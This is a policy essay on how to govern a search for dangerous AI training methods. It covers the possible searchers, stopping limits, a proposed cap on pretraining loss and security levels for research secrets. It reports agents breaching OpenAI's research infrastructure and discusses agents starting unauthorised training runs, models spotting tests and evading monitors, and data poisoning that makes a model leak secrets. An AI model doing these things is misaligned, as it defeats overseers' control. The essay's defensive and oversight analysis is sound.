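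Companies can't meaningfully discipline an AI agent and courts can't punish one, so responsibility has to stay with the person who set the task and the company that supplied the compute. The American policy on dangerous biological research gives the lead scientist the duty to halt work, even if someone else ran the experiment. The equivalent in AI would be to name a person responsible for each agent-run experiment and give them enough time to review it. That job is already demanding at OpenAI, where more than two thirds of researchers run four or more agents at once at their daily peak.

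The agents can also be a security problem. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it ran training on. Anyone with access to a strong agent can use it to search, so a rule about which organisations may search does little unless it also covers who may use such agents for AI research.

### How many groups could search

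Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute people had used to develop new methods. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of their time. For each one, he calculated the total operations needed to train every model in the original paper. He also recorded the power of the hardware where he could. Nine of the 36 took almost no training compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

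He then checked how many of these innovations a strict cap on compute would have ruled out. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half, as would a limit of eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server. The experiments in the transformer paper used 4×10¹⁹ operations, and repeating them would cost about $30 at 2025 prices.

However, the innovations that fit are mostly old. Eighteen of Barnett's 36 took less than 10²¹ operations, but none of the eight from 2024 did, and seven of those eight took more than 6×10²². Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that, if this trend continues, innovations will take a median of 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s by 2028. At the same prices, those operations would cost about $670,000, which many companies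 and some universities could pay.

The total compute needed for a search is higher. Papers seldom include failed experiments, and later tests at large scale often take much more compute than the first ones. Barnett's sample also omits post-training and everything closed companies did not publish. But researchers who were short of compute would probably have found ways to test the same ideas with less.

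The figures suggest that thousands of groups could invent an important component, but only a few could show that it works in a frontier-sized run. Seven of the 36 innovations came from universities, and six of those seven took less than 10²¹ operations. Barnett also concludes that American limits on chip exports are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much in rival states, which already have enough hardware for this kind of work. Assigning the search to one organisation would not stop the others, so a funder can mainly choose who gets extra money, compute and access.

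### Five possible searchers

Nobody has measured most of the qualities in the next table, so its entries are rough judgements.

| Searcher | Skill and compute | Incentives | Security | Accountability | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Highest, with the strongest internal models | Profits from using a find | Well funded, but agents have breached it | Shareholders, regulators, invited evaluators | Adds to an existing lead |
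| University or small laboratory | Good at ideas, short of compute for large tests | Credit for publishing, or returns for investors | Usually weak | Funders and review boards | Low |
| Government laboratory | Can buy compute, must recruit staff | National advantage | Potentially the best | Legislature, if secrecy allows | High, in one state |
| Joint international body | Can pool both | Mixed, as members disagree | Depends on the weakest member | Member states together | Low among members, high towards outsiders |
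| Independent safety organisation | Skilled but small, borrows compute and models | Closest to the purpose of the search | Varies | Its board and donors | Low while it stays small |

A frontier developer can already do every stage of the work, from the first idea to a full-size training run. It may find the method in its ordinary business, so a defensive search there would add few people who know the secret. Another reason to build automated researchers, according to OpenAI, is that they could work on safety and on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. But a defensive purpose would give a developer a respectable reason to do profitable work it already wanted to do. Regulators would have trouble telling defensive research from commercial research because the experiments are the same.

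Universities have contributed more to AI algorithms than their budgets would suggest. Academics developed AdamW, a widely used procedure for adjusting a model during training, and FlashAttention, a faster way to run a central part of the transformer. Spreading a search across several universities would also keep any of them from gaining much power. But academics build careers on publication, students move on every few years, and campus networks are hard to secure. A small company can keep secrets more easily, but its investors expect it to use what it finds. Neither universities nor small companies can easily test a method at the scale where it might matter, so if they found nothing, a regulator would be much less reassured than if a frontier developer found nothing.

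Governments have run nuclear weapons laboratories for decades, so they know how to vet staff and keep technical work secret. A government laboratory would have nothing to sell, and it could pass a warning straight to a regulator. But a state that runs the search alone may want a breakthrough for its military or its spies. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended something much more ambitious than a search, a programme like the Manhattan Project so that the United States would be first to build artificial general intelligence. A state can also use secrecy to keep legislators from asking questions, and a rival that learned of a government's search laboratory would probably assume the worst and build its own.

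A joint international body could reduce that rivalry, because its members would all learn of a breakthrough at the same time. Countries already share very expensive research equipment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in 2023 for a network of non-profit laboratories under multilateral governance to develop defences against dangerous AI, and the *AI 2040* plan includes a consortium. But unlike CERN, which publishes its results, this body would have to keep secrets among states that distrust each other. If five members each had an independent 14 per cent chance of leaking a find, the chance of at least one leak would be 53 per cent. Setting up such a body would also take years, and companies might find the method themselves in that time.

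An independent safety organisation has the motives best suited to a defensive search, and it can stop after a warning without disappointing customers. But it isn't independent in practice, because it needs developers' models, data and perhaps chips. METR's work at Anthropic shows this problem, even though METR was only evaluating. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR notes that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access.

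Another, longer-term danger is that a safety organisation conducting the search could become a frontier developer itself. To search seriously, it will need more compute, and investors are the easiest source of money for it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to benefit humanity and is now a frontier developer. So is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded because they were worried about safety.

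The best choice depends on the kind of breakthrough people expect. If Byrnes is right that the experiments can be cheap, a small, well-guarded team in a government laboratory or safety organisation might be enough, and choosing a frontier developer, with its commercial interest, would be a needless risk. If his critics are right that the experiments must be large, the realistic options are a frontier developer under outside control or a public body that can borrow a developer's chips, staff and internal models.

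### The conflict of interest

The organisations most able to find a breakthrough are also the ones that would earn the most from it. Their leaders do warn about the dangers. Anthropic wrote in June that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development (Scientific American). Fortune observed that the company was preparing to go public at the time, with a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

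These warnings deserve some credit, since a general slowdown would cost both companies money. But a company might also issue them because it wants everyone to slow down and does not want to do so alone. They are little evidence of what either company would do with a hundredfold gain that its rivals lacked.

A made-up example shows how the conflict could distort a decision. Suppose a new method is worth $10 billion to the company that found it, and using it would cause $50 billion of expected harm. Lawsuits, fines and lost customers would cost the company $5 billion, a tenth of that harm, so it would gain $5 billion by going ahead. Counting all the harm, but leaving out any benefit to customers, society would lose $40 billion. The company would hold back for financial reasons only if its own staff estimated the expected harm at more than $100 billion.

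Competition makes the problem worse. A company that expects a rival to find the method within a year can argue that most of the harm will happen anyway. It then counts only the extra harm from going first, but all of its own profit. People inside the company can make this argument sincerely.

A disagreement over Anthropic's risk report suggests that self-assessment can be too lenient even when a company invites scrutiny. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. One case does not establish a pattern, but an internal reviewer might have found the second conclusion harder to state.

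On 7 August 2026, OpenAI moved its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. Researchers shifted to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop, so total use hardly changed. OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to compute under new controls. In a defensive search, an order to stop one experiment may likewise free chips for another that is just as risky.

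The other searchers also have conflicts of interest, though usually with less money at stake. A professor wants credit for a discovery, a defence ministry wants an advantage, and a safety organisation may find it easier to raise money after an alarming result. A different searcher would be biased in a different direction, so it is worth asking whether the same people need to make both decisions.

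### Separating the search from decisions on use

One team could look for the method, and a different body could decide whether anyone may use it to train a larger candidate model, put it into a product or tell others about it. The United States made a similar separation in nuclear power. Its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until 1974, when Congress abolished the commission and gave the two jobs to different agencies.

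No frontier developer has gone that far. At OpenAI, the people who decide whether to scale, pause or deploy work for the company that would profit. Anthropic plans to go part of the way. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the division of compute, but the plan does not give them the power to decide.

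In a stronger version, a public body might pay a frontier developer a fixed fee for staff, chips and the use of its internal models. The fee would be the same whether the search succeeded or failed, so the staff would have no financial reason to exaggerate a result or continue past a warning. Before starting, the developer would give up the right to use anything it found for a set period unless the public body agreed. The public body would hold the results and make the decisions.

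Enforcing such an agreement would be hard. The developer's researchers would remember the method, and a modern training recipe combines so many changes that an auditor could easily miss one. Researchers elsewhere in the company might also discover the method independently, and nobody could prove that they hadn't heard about it from colleagues. Checking compliance would require access to the training code and to records of who had the idea and when, which companies guard closely.

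The deciding body would have its own bias, toward refusal, because it would be blamed for approving a method that caused a disaster, but hardly anyone would notice if it blocked one that would have made medical research much cheaper. Requiring it to give written reasons and reconsider each refusal after a fixed time would help. The body also needs members who understand the method, which means more people will know the secret.

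Companies would probably refuse these terms unless a law required them or the fee was very high, because a frontier developer's chips and researchers have other profitable uses. Outside control over large training runs would be easier to arrange than control over ideas. The company could still run small experiments, but thousands of other groups can run those too.

### Minimum conditions for a searcher

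No law sets out what an organisation must do to qualify to conduct this kind of search. The problems described above suggest some minimum conditions, which apply equally to public laboratories and companies.

1. A named person answers for each line of research, including work by AI agents, and can stop it. The records are good enough for someone else to reconstruct what the agents tried.
2. The searcher has enough compute to test a method at several scales, or a firm agreement to borrow it.
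3. People who do not profit from a find decide whether anyone may use it, and the searcher accepts this in writing before the first experiment.
4. Outside examiners can inspect the experiments and the compute accounts. They can publish their overall conclusions without the searcher's consent, even if they must leave out technical details. METR could share its main conclusions about Anthropic and disclose that redactions had taken place, but it didn't get to complete the check on compute.
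5. Salaries, bonuses and further funding do not depend on finding a breakthrough.
6. Outsiders have tested the searcher's security before work begins, including its defences against its own agents.
7. The searcher has a plan for using a head start and has named the regulator or other body that would act on its warning.

A frontier developer could meet the second condition now but would have most trouble with the third. An independent safety organisation is in the opposite position. The two would therefore probably have to work together, with the safety organisation or a public body having the power to stop the work.

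## Setting limits and stopping points before a search begins

An outside body with the power to stop a search should define what it is watching for before the first experiment, because a promising result gives everyone involved reasons to continue. The researchers will have months of work at stake, their employer may have billions, and a rival may be close behind. People in that position can usually find a reason why the latest result falls just short of what they meant by dangerous.

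Medical researchers often write down in advance which results would end a drug trial early, and an independent committee checks the data as they come in. An algorithmic search is harder to plan for because nobody knows beforehand what a discovery will look like. Its limits have to use quantities that are measurable for any method, such as compute, efficiency gains and the abilities of the candidate model.

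Some limits will turn out to be too low, which stops harmless work, or too high, which may reassure people who ought to worry. The people who set a limit can still change it, but if they must do so in writing, others can see who changed it, when, and after which result.

### The contents of a written approval

There is no standard form for such an approval. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or another AI system without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), a paper from a workshop on the subject, pointed out that the criteria for meaningful approval were still unclear. The approach below is one option.

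The first item to set is the scope, or which parts of the training process the team may change and which require further permission. A scope such as "improve pretraining efficiency" is too broad because it would cover almost anything. Since AI agents may be running the experiments, the software that launches training runs should also enforce the scope, for example by refusing jobs above a certain size. If the team accidentally finds something outside the scope, it should stop then too.

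Next comes the compute budget, both for the whole search and for the largest single run. A budget in raw operations fails in exactly the case that matters. Suppose, in an invented example, that the signatories want no candidate model stronger than the best existing method could produce with 10²⁴ operations. The team measures a fourfold gain in a run of 10²⁰ operations and a tenfold gain at 10²¹. If the gain keeps growing at that pace, larger runs would look like this:

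| Operations in the run | Gain over the old method | Operations the old method would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4 (measured) | 4×10²⁰ |
| 10²¹ | 10 (measured) | 10²² |
| 10²² | 25 (forecast) | 2.5×10²³ |
| 10²³ | 62.5 (forecast) | 6.25×10²⁴ |

The run at 10²³ operations would use only a tenth of 10²⁴, but its model would exceed the intended limit about sixfold. The largest run that stays within the limit is about 2.7×10²² operations. The signatories should therefore express the limit in operations of the old method and ask for a new forecast before each larger run. A forecast from two points is unreliable, so they should also use the pessimistic end of its range. If the gain at 10²² operations could be five times the forecast, even a run of that size would be too large.

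The definition of a dangerous result should have at least two parts, one for the method and one for the model. A method that produces a tenfold gain in one step might justify halting work even if the model used to find it is too small to harm anyone. The trigger for the model could be an ability, such as finding unknown software flaws unaided, or a sign that it can evade the people monitoring it. The signatories should also decide what happens if a test breaks or nobody can interpret the result. Stopping in either case removes the temptation to leave an awkward test unfinished.

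Any one of several named people should be able to halt the work, but restarting it should require the outside body's agreement, because an unnecessary halt wastes only days or weeks, while a dangerous method cannot be unlearned once it is found. An order to halt also has to cover the chips it frees, since OpenAI's researchers quickly moved to other models when the company restricted Astra in August. Large developers can stop when they choose to, as OpenAI did with some of its work twice in 2026, but the decision to stop a search should not depend on whether its managers feel alarmed at the time.

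The approval should name who must be told about a dangerous result and how soon. The American policy on pathogen research, with its 24-hour reporting deadline, is a reasonable model. An expiry date is also useful, since a limit based on this year's methods may be meaningless after another year of progress.

### Triggers based on automated research

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company observes or expects a sufficient speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

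A trigger based on expectations can take effect while there is still time to prepare. Waiting for proof is slow: METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and in that time a company moving at twice its earlier pace makes progress that used to take about five months. The weakness of such a trigger is that it relies on the company's own judgement. METR had already thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models crossed an early warning threshold. An approval for a search could reduce the problem by letting an outside evaluator declare the trigger met without the searcher's agreement.

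The workshop paper proposed safeguards for when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when agents do the work. They should be able to detect agents that badly misuse compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. They should also quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks and secure their critical software against theft, including by AI systems. The safeguard on compute matters most for a search, because an agent that can start its own runs can exceed any compute budget.

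Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast AI advances, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed an if-then version of it. Under an if-then rule, people agree beforehand on what must happen if a condition is met. For example, if a model can automate a certain share of AI research, its developer must have a certain level of security before training a stronger one. Such a rule is easier to accept than an immediate cap because nobody has to slow down until the condition is met. But somebody must be able to measure the condition in time, and an algorithmic breakthrough could carry a developer past several conditions in one training run.

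### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds internal monitoring, specifies that the audits are independent, and describes the four measures as layers of protection for frontier models. The Accord is "morally binding", and federal legislation may follow.

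Those layers would suit a search well. A board could approve the limits, internal monitors could watch the experiments, and auditors could check that the team stopped when it should have. But a company that broke its own limit under a voluntary agreement would face no legal penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, takes a more favorable view. He noted that the companies had agreed to set safety standards and best practices, and he thinks a common limit on training would help them do that.

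### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

The limit Altman had in mind came from his chief scientist, Pachocki. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that frontier developers commit to common limits based on pretraining loss "and other measurements", and not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

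A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

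loss per token = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln(*p*ᵢ),

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This average is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is *e* raised to that power.

Pachocki argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly use an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a huge body of text. He therefore regards loss as a measure of general ability that stays useful longer than benchmarks do. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main loss values from OpenAI's record, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the range of losses where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. The right-hand column converts each loss into a probability.

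| Model or range | Loss per token | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% |
| Top of the flagged range | 0.70 | 50% |
| Bottom of the flagged range | 0.68 | 51% |

(The typical probability is a geometric mean, and the text is computer code, which is easier to predict than most prose.)

Even small steps could matter because, according to Faisal, Pachocki places the first transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity just below 0.8. Pachocki does not know which abilities the 0.68–0.70 range will bring, and he warns that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects current alignment checks to work less well in that range and models to recognise more often when they are being tested. He wants developers to have shared norms for evaluating such models by the time anyone first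 uses one. He did not set the first limit at 0.70 or any other number.

For governing algorithms, loss has an advantage over compute. More efficient pretraining makes a compute threshold too lenient, whereas a limit on loss still applies to the stronger model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who makes a similar point, that loss is a better measure than compute alone because so much recent progress comes from efficiency. Loss is also a practical stopping point because a team can measure it during a run and stop before training is complete. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so an approving body could reject a run before it starts.

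### How fast the loss is falling

OpenAI released the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the old rate, the same drops would take 2.7 and 3.6 years.

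The cause of the break is uncertain, and it affects how long the new rate will last. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) thinks METR should have considered the mundane possibility that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once, with plenty of spare compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 in much the same way. If that explains the break, the fall should slow once the backlog is used up, but it may not if AI-driven research is the main cause.

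The sevenfold figure also depends on the slow early rate. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and usually makes longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so an uncorrected record would understate the earlier progress. If loss had really been falling by 0.04 a year early on, the speed-up would be about fourfold. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text.

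Broader measures of capability don't show the same sudden break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better answers. A limit tied to a level of loss doesn't depend on resolving these disagreements, but a deadline for having safeguards ready does, and it is safer to assume the fast rate when setting one.

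### Comparing models with different tokenizers

A limit on loss per token is unfair to some developers because tokens differ in size. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each Anthropic token therefore contains less text and is easier to predict, so a naive comparison of loss per token would put Anthropic much closer to any fixed limit.

The remedy is to divide by the size of the tokens. A byte is a fixed unit of stored text, about one letter in English, and

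loss per byte = loss per token ÷ bytes per token.

Take two imaginary models and a file of 16,000 bytes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Tokens in the file | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Total loss on the file | 3,040 | 3,250 |
| Loss per byte | 0.190 | 0.203 |

Model B has a lower loss per token than Model A, but it makes more predictions on the same file, so its total loss is 7 per cent higher. Under a limit of 0.70 per token, B would be forbidden and A would be allowed, although A is the better predictor. The equivalent limit per byte is 0.175 for both models, which is 0.56 per token for B.

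OpenAI employees replied to such criticism that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The arithmetic is easy, but the comparison must also use the same text for both models, because code and prose give very different values and companies train on different mixtures of them. It should also give each model the same amount of preceding text, measured in bytes, since more context makes the next token easier to predict.

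OpenAI can't hand over its private code as test data, because once rivals have it, nobody can be sure that it has stayed out of their training data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. The third party would need to keep the text secret, replace it regularly and run the tests itself. It would also have to choose the text carefully, because a model strong in biology might look harmless if the dataset were all Python code.

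In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) objects to the units and also argues that a measure of how well a model compresses text doesn't show what an agent will do with access to real systems. He would test whether models complete tasks, respect the limits on their access and behave safely in isolation. Those tests are closer to the danger, but Pachocki expects tests of this kind to become less reliable as models learn to recognise them. A developer would therefore be unwise to depend on either compression measures or behavioural tests alone.

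A lower loss doesn't guarantee more accurate predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a model which becomes more confident must also become sufficiently more accurate, or its perplexity will get worse. Imagine ten questions with two possible answers each. One model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 nine times and 0.0001 once. The other gives it 0.6 eight times and 0.3 twice. The first model gets nine right and the second eight, but the first has the higher average loss, 0.93 compared with 0.65. Nearly all of its loss comes from a single confident mistake. Such cases tend to average out over a large body of text, but they are a reason not to base a rule on a small difference in loss.

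### Progress that loss does not measure

Pretraining loss also does not reflect post-training, which is largely why GPT-4o and o3 could score so differently. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which a limit on loss would have missed. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws built around ever larger pretraining runs might fail as companies turned to reasoning at the time of use.

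In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on pretraining loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a general capability index rose 52 per cent as fast as among the best open models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds for closed companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. He is unsure that it does, especially since a company facing a cap would put more effort into everything the cap didn't cover.

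Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki and supports shared measures for pacing. But according to Lorica, Anthropic worries that a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Larsen and colleagues think that post-training alone may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the cap.

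These objections show that the cap is incomplete, but not that it would be harmful. Larsen and colleagues favour it even in its present form, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, though Pachocki did not name one.

### Cheating and stored-up algorithms

Companies usually want their models to look as capable as possible on benchmarks, but a cap gives them a reason to make their models look less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the crude example of a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z, so its loss is infinite on any test text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could also choose training data that raises the loss slightly and does little damage to the abilities it sells. To catch this, auditors would need to be able to read the training code and data, and to train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Some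 cases would still be ambiguous, because a company might have good technical reasons to predict several tokens at once or to change its tokenizer.

Davidmanheim still considers loss harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives. A searcher who controls both the method and the test has the most opportunity to cheat, which is a reason for the outside body to run the test.

A more serious problem is that a cap on models does not limit the discovery of algorithms. Companies could keep finding better methods while they waited, and Larsen and colleagues call the resulting store of unused progress an overhang. Suppose that efficiency improves tenfold a year and a cap lasts two years. The first large run after the cap ends could then use a hundredfold gain, the same jump as an algorithmic breakthrough, even if nobody had made a dramatic discovery. Someone who stole the methods could use them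 before the cap ended. Larsen and colleagues think the delay is still worth having unless the faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and they would like the cap much more if it came with limits on algorithmic research.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Davidmanheim's post, would rather cap the compute that companies may use, or require a delay before they deploy new models. Those measures have overhangs too. According to Larsen and colleagues, a company that diverts compute from research can later move it back, and a delay in deployment leaves the company with stronger models that it has not yet released. A limit on pretraining algorithms would rule out a defensive search unless regulators granted an exception, while a cap on loss would allow the search and restrict only the size of the candidate models.

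Stein-Perlman also doubts that anyone knows how to obtain strong evidence that it is safe to resume after a pause. Pachocki's milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, is a start, but someone would have to specify how well the successor must work and on which models. A search could have the same problem if its approval defines when to stop but not what would justify restarting, because the decision would then fall to people who have already seen the result and may want to use it. A workable approval might, for example, keep the halt in force until the new monitoring method finds a stated share of the faults that outside testers have hidden in a candidate model.

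## Keeping findings from leaking during the search

When a search team halts its experiments, it still has the results, and everyone who has seen them can pass them on. The outside body that decides whether work may resume needs to see them too. A growing group of people therefore has to keep the results secret, possibly for years, while continuing to work with them.

### Why a method is harder to guard than a model

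The "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) named model weights and algorithmic secrets as the two key assets AI labs had to protect. Weights are easier to protect because they are large files. In a RAND report that year, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five levels of security for weights. From the second level up, developers keep weights on servers rather than laptops.

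A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the building. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and the link to the outside carries at most one megabyte a second, an intruder would need about 12 days of continuous copying to take them, which gives the developer time to notice. But a 20-kilobyte description of a training method would pass through the same link in a fiftieth of a second.

A tighter cap barely helps protect the description. At one kilobyte a second, sending out the weights would take almost 32 years, but the description would take only 20 seconds. A thief could also bypass the network by reading the description over the phone. Twenty kilobytes is roughly 3,300 words of English, which would take about 22 minutes to read aloud.

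A method exists in many places, including code, design documents, chat messages, slides for managers and the memories of the people who worked on it. Some methods, such as a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, are too big to remember. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Knowing what doesn't work is valuable too, because it lets a rival skip the same failed experiments.

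### How a secret gets out

A July 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extends the earlier framework from weights to insights. It draws on published cases and the judgement of 20 experts. Ten met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, and ten contributed remotely. The researchers also held eight 45-minute interviews. The experts rated which attackers could use each route and how well defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find security levels that were too weak or too strict.

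Only one of the panel's 20 members was listed as an expert in AI research, and one in AI safety. The rest came from security, so the panel was better placed to judge what would stop a spy than how the defences would affect research.

The resulting list has 44 routes, which the researchers don't claim is complete.

| Type of route | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Attacking software that nobody has updated |
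| Misusing real credentials | 3 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Breaking the access controls | 2 | Stealing a key that the whole system relies on |
| Going around the access controls | 2 | Finding a forgotten, unprotected copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Using a coding assistant to see restricted code |
| Recruiting or manipulating people | 7 | Bribing a researcher |
| Unexpected access to data or networks | 9 | Hiding a microphone in a meeting room |
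| Physical access | 9 | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Planting malicious code in free software the team uses |

Thirty-eight of these also threaten weights. The other six are former employees, friendly conversations designed to draw out secrets, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance devices inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning a model's training data so that it later copies secrets to a less protected place. Most of the six work only because the thief has so little to take. A few lines on a whiteboard may be enough, whereas nobody could steal a terabyte of data by looking at it. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, hired testers captured sensitive information in 91 per cent of attempts just by looking around.

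The experts worried most about people. They also thought even an amateur could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

In a San Francisco criminal case, prosecutors say that an OpenAI engineer hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, where it stayed for several days (Associated Press, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, 2026). They also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026).

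No court has convicted Alfozan. His lawyer says prosecutors admitted they had found no new evidence for the theory that he was stealing trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). A judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond in November, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors want him back in custody. If the allegations are true, guarding against only one route for leaks would not have been enough.

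### Five attackers and five security levels

The framework has five insight security levels (ISLs), each meant to stop one class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| ISL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| ISL3 | Criminal group, industrial spies or an insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
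| ISL4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| ISL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

(An insider has far less money and help than the other attackers at ISL3 but starts with access.)

Each level includes everything below it and assumes suitable protection for the weights.

**ISL1** adds so little to ordinary office security that researchers would hardly notice it. The developer keeps internal test models off the public internet and installs software that detects intruders.

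At **ISL2**, the organisation applies good practice everywhere. It encrypts every device that holds an insight, bans sending insights by text or personal email, and shares sensitive results only with the teams that need them. It cuts off departing employees' access promptly and protects staff who report security problems. These measures still cost little, though ending open sharing would be a real change at many companies.

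**ISL3** adds formal secrecy labels, background checks, and software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff. Researchers may use only company devices and, with rare exceptions, may not use USB drives. The restrictions at this level slow people down noticeably, but defence contractors already work under similar ones.

Under **ISL4**, the organisation disconnects its most sensitive production systems from the internet, bans phones from some rooms, and requires two people to be present to open the most sensitive material. Staff need approval for foreign travel, must report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and are searched when they leave secure areas.

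ISL4 also forbids coding assistants that send data to an outside company. A frontier developer can run its own agents in-house, but a university or safety organisation that rents agents over the internet would lose access to them and much of its ability to search.

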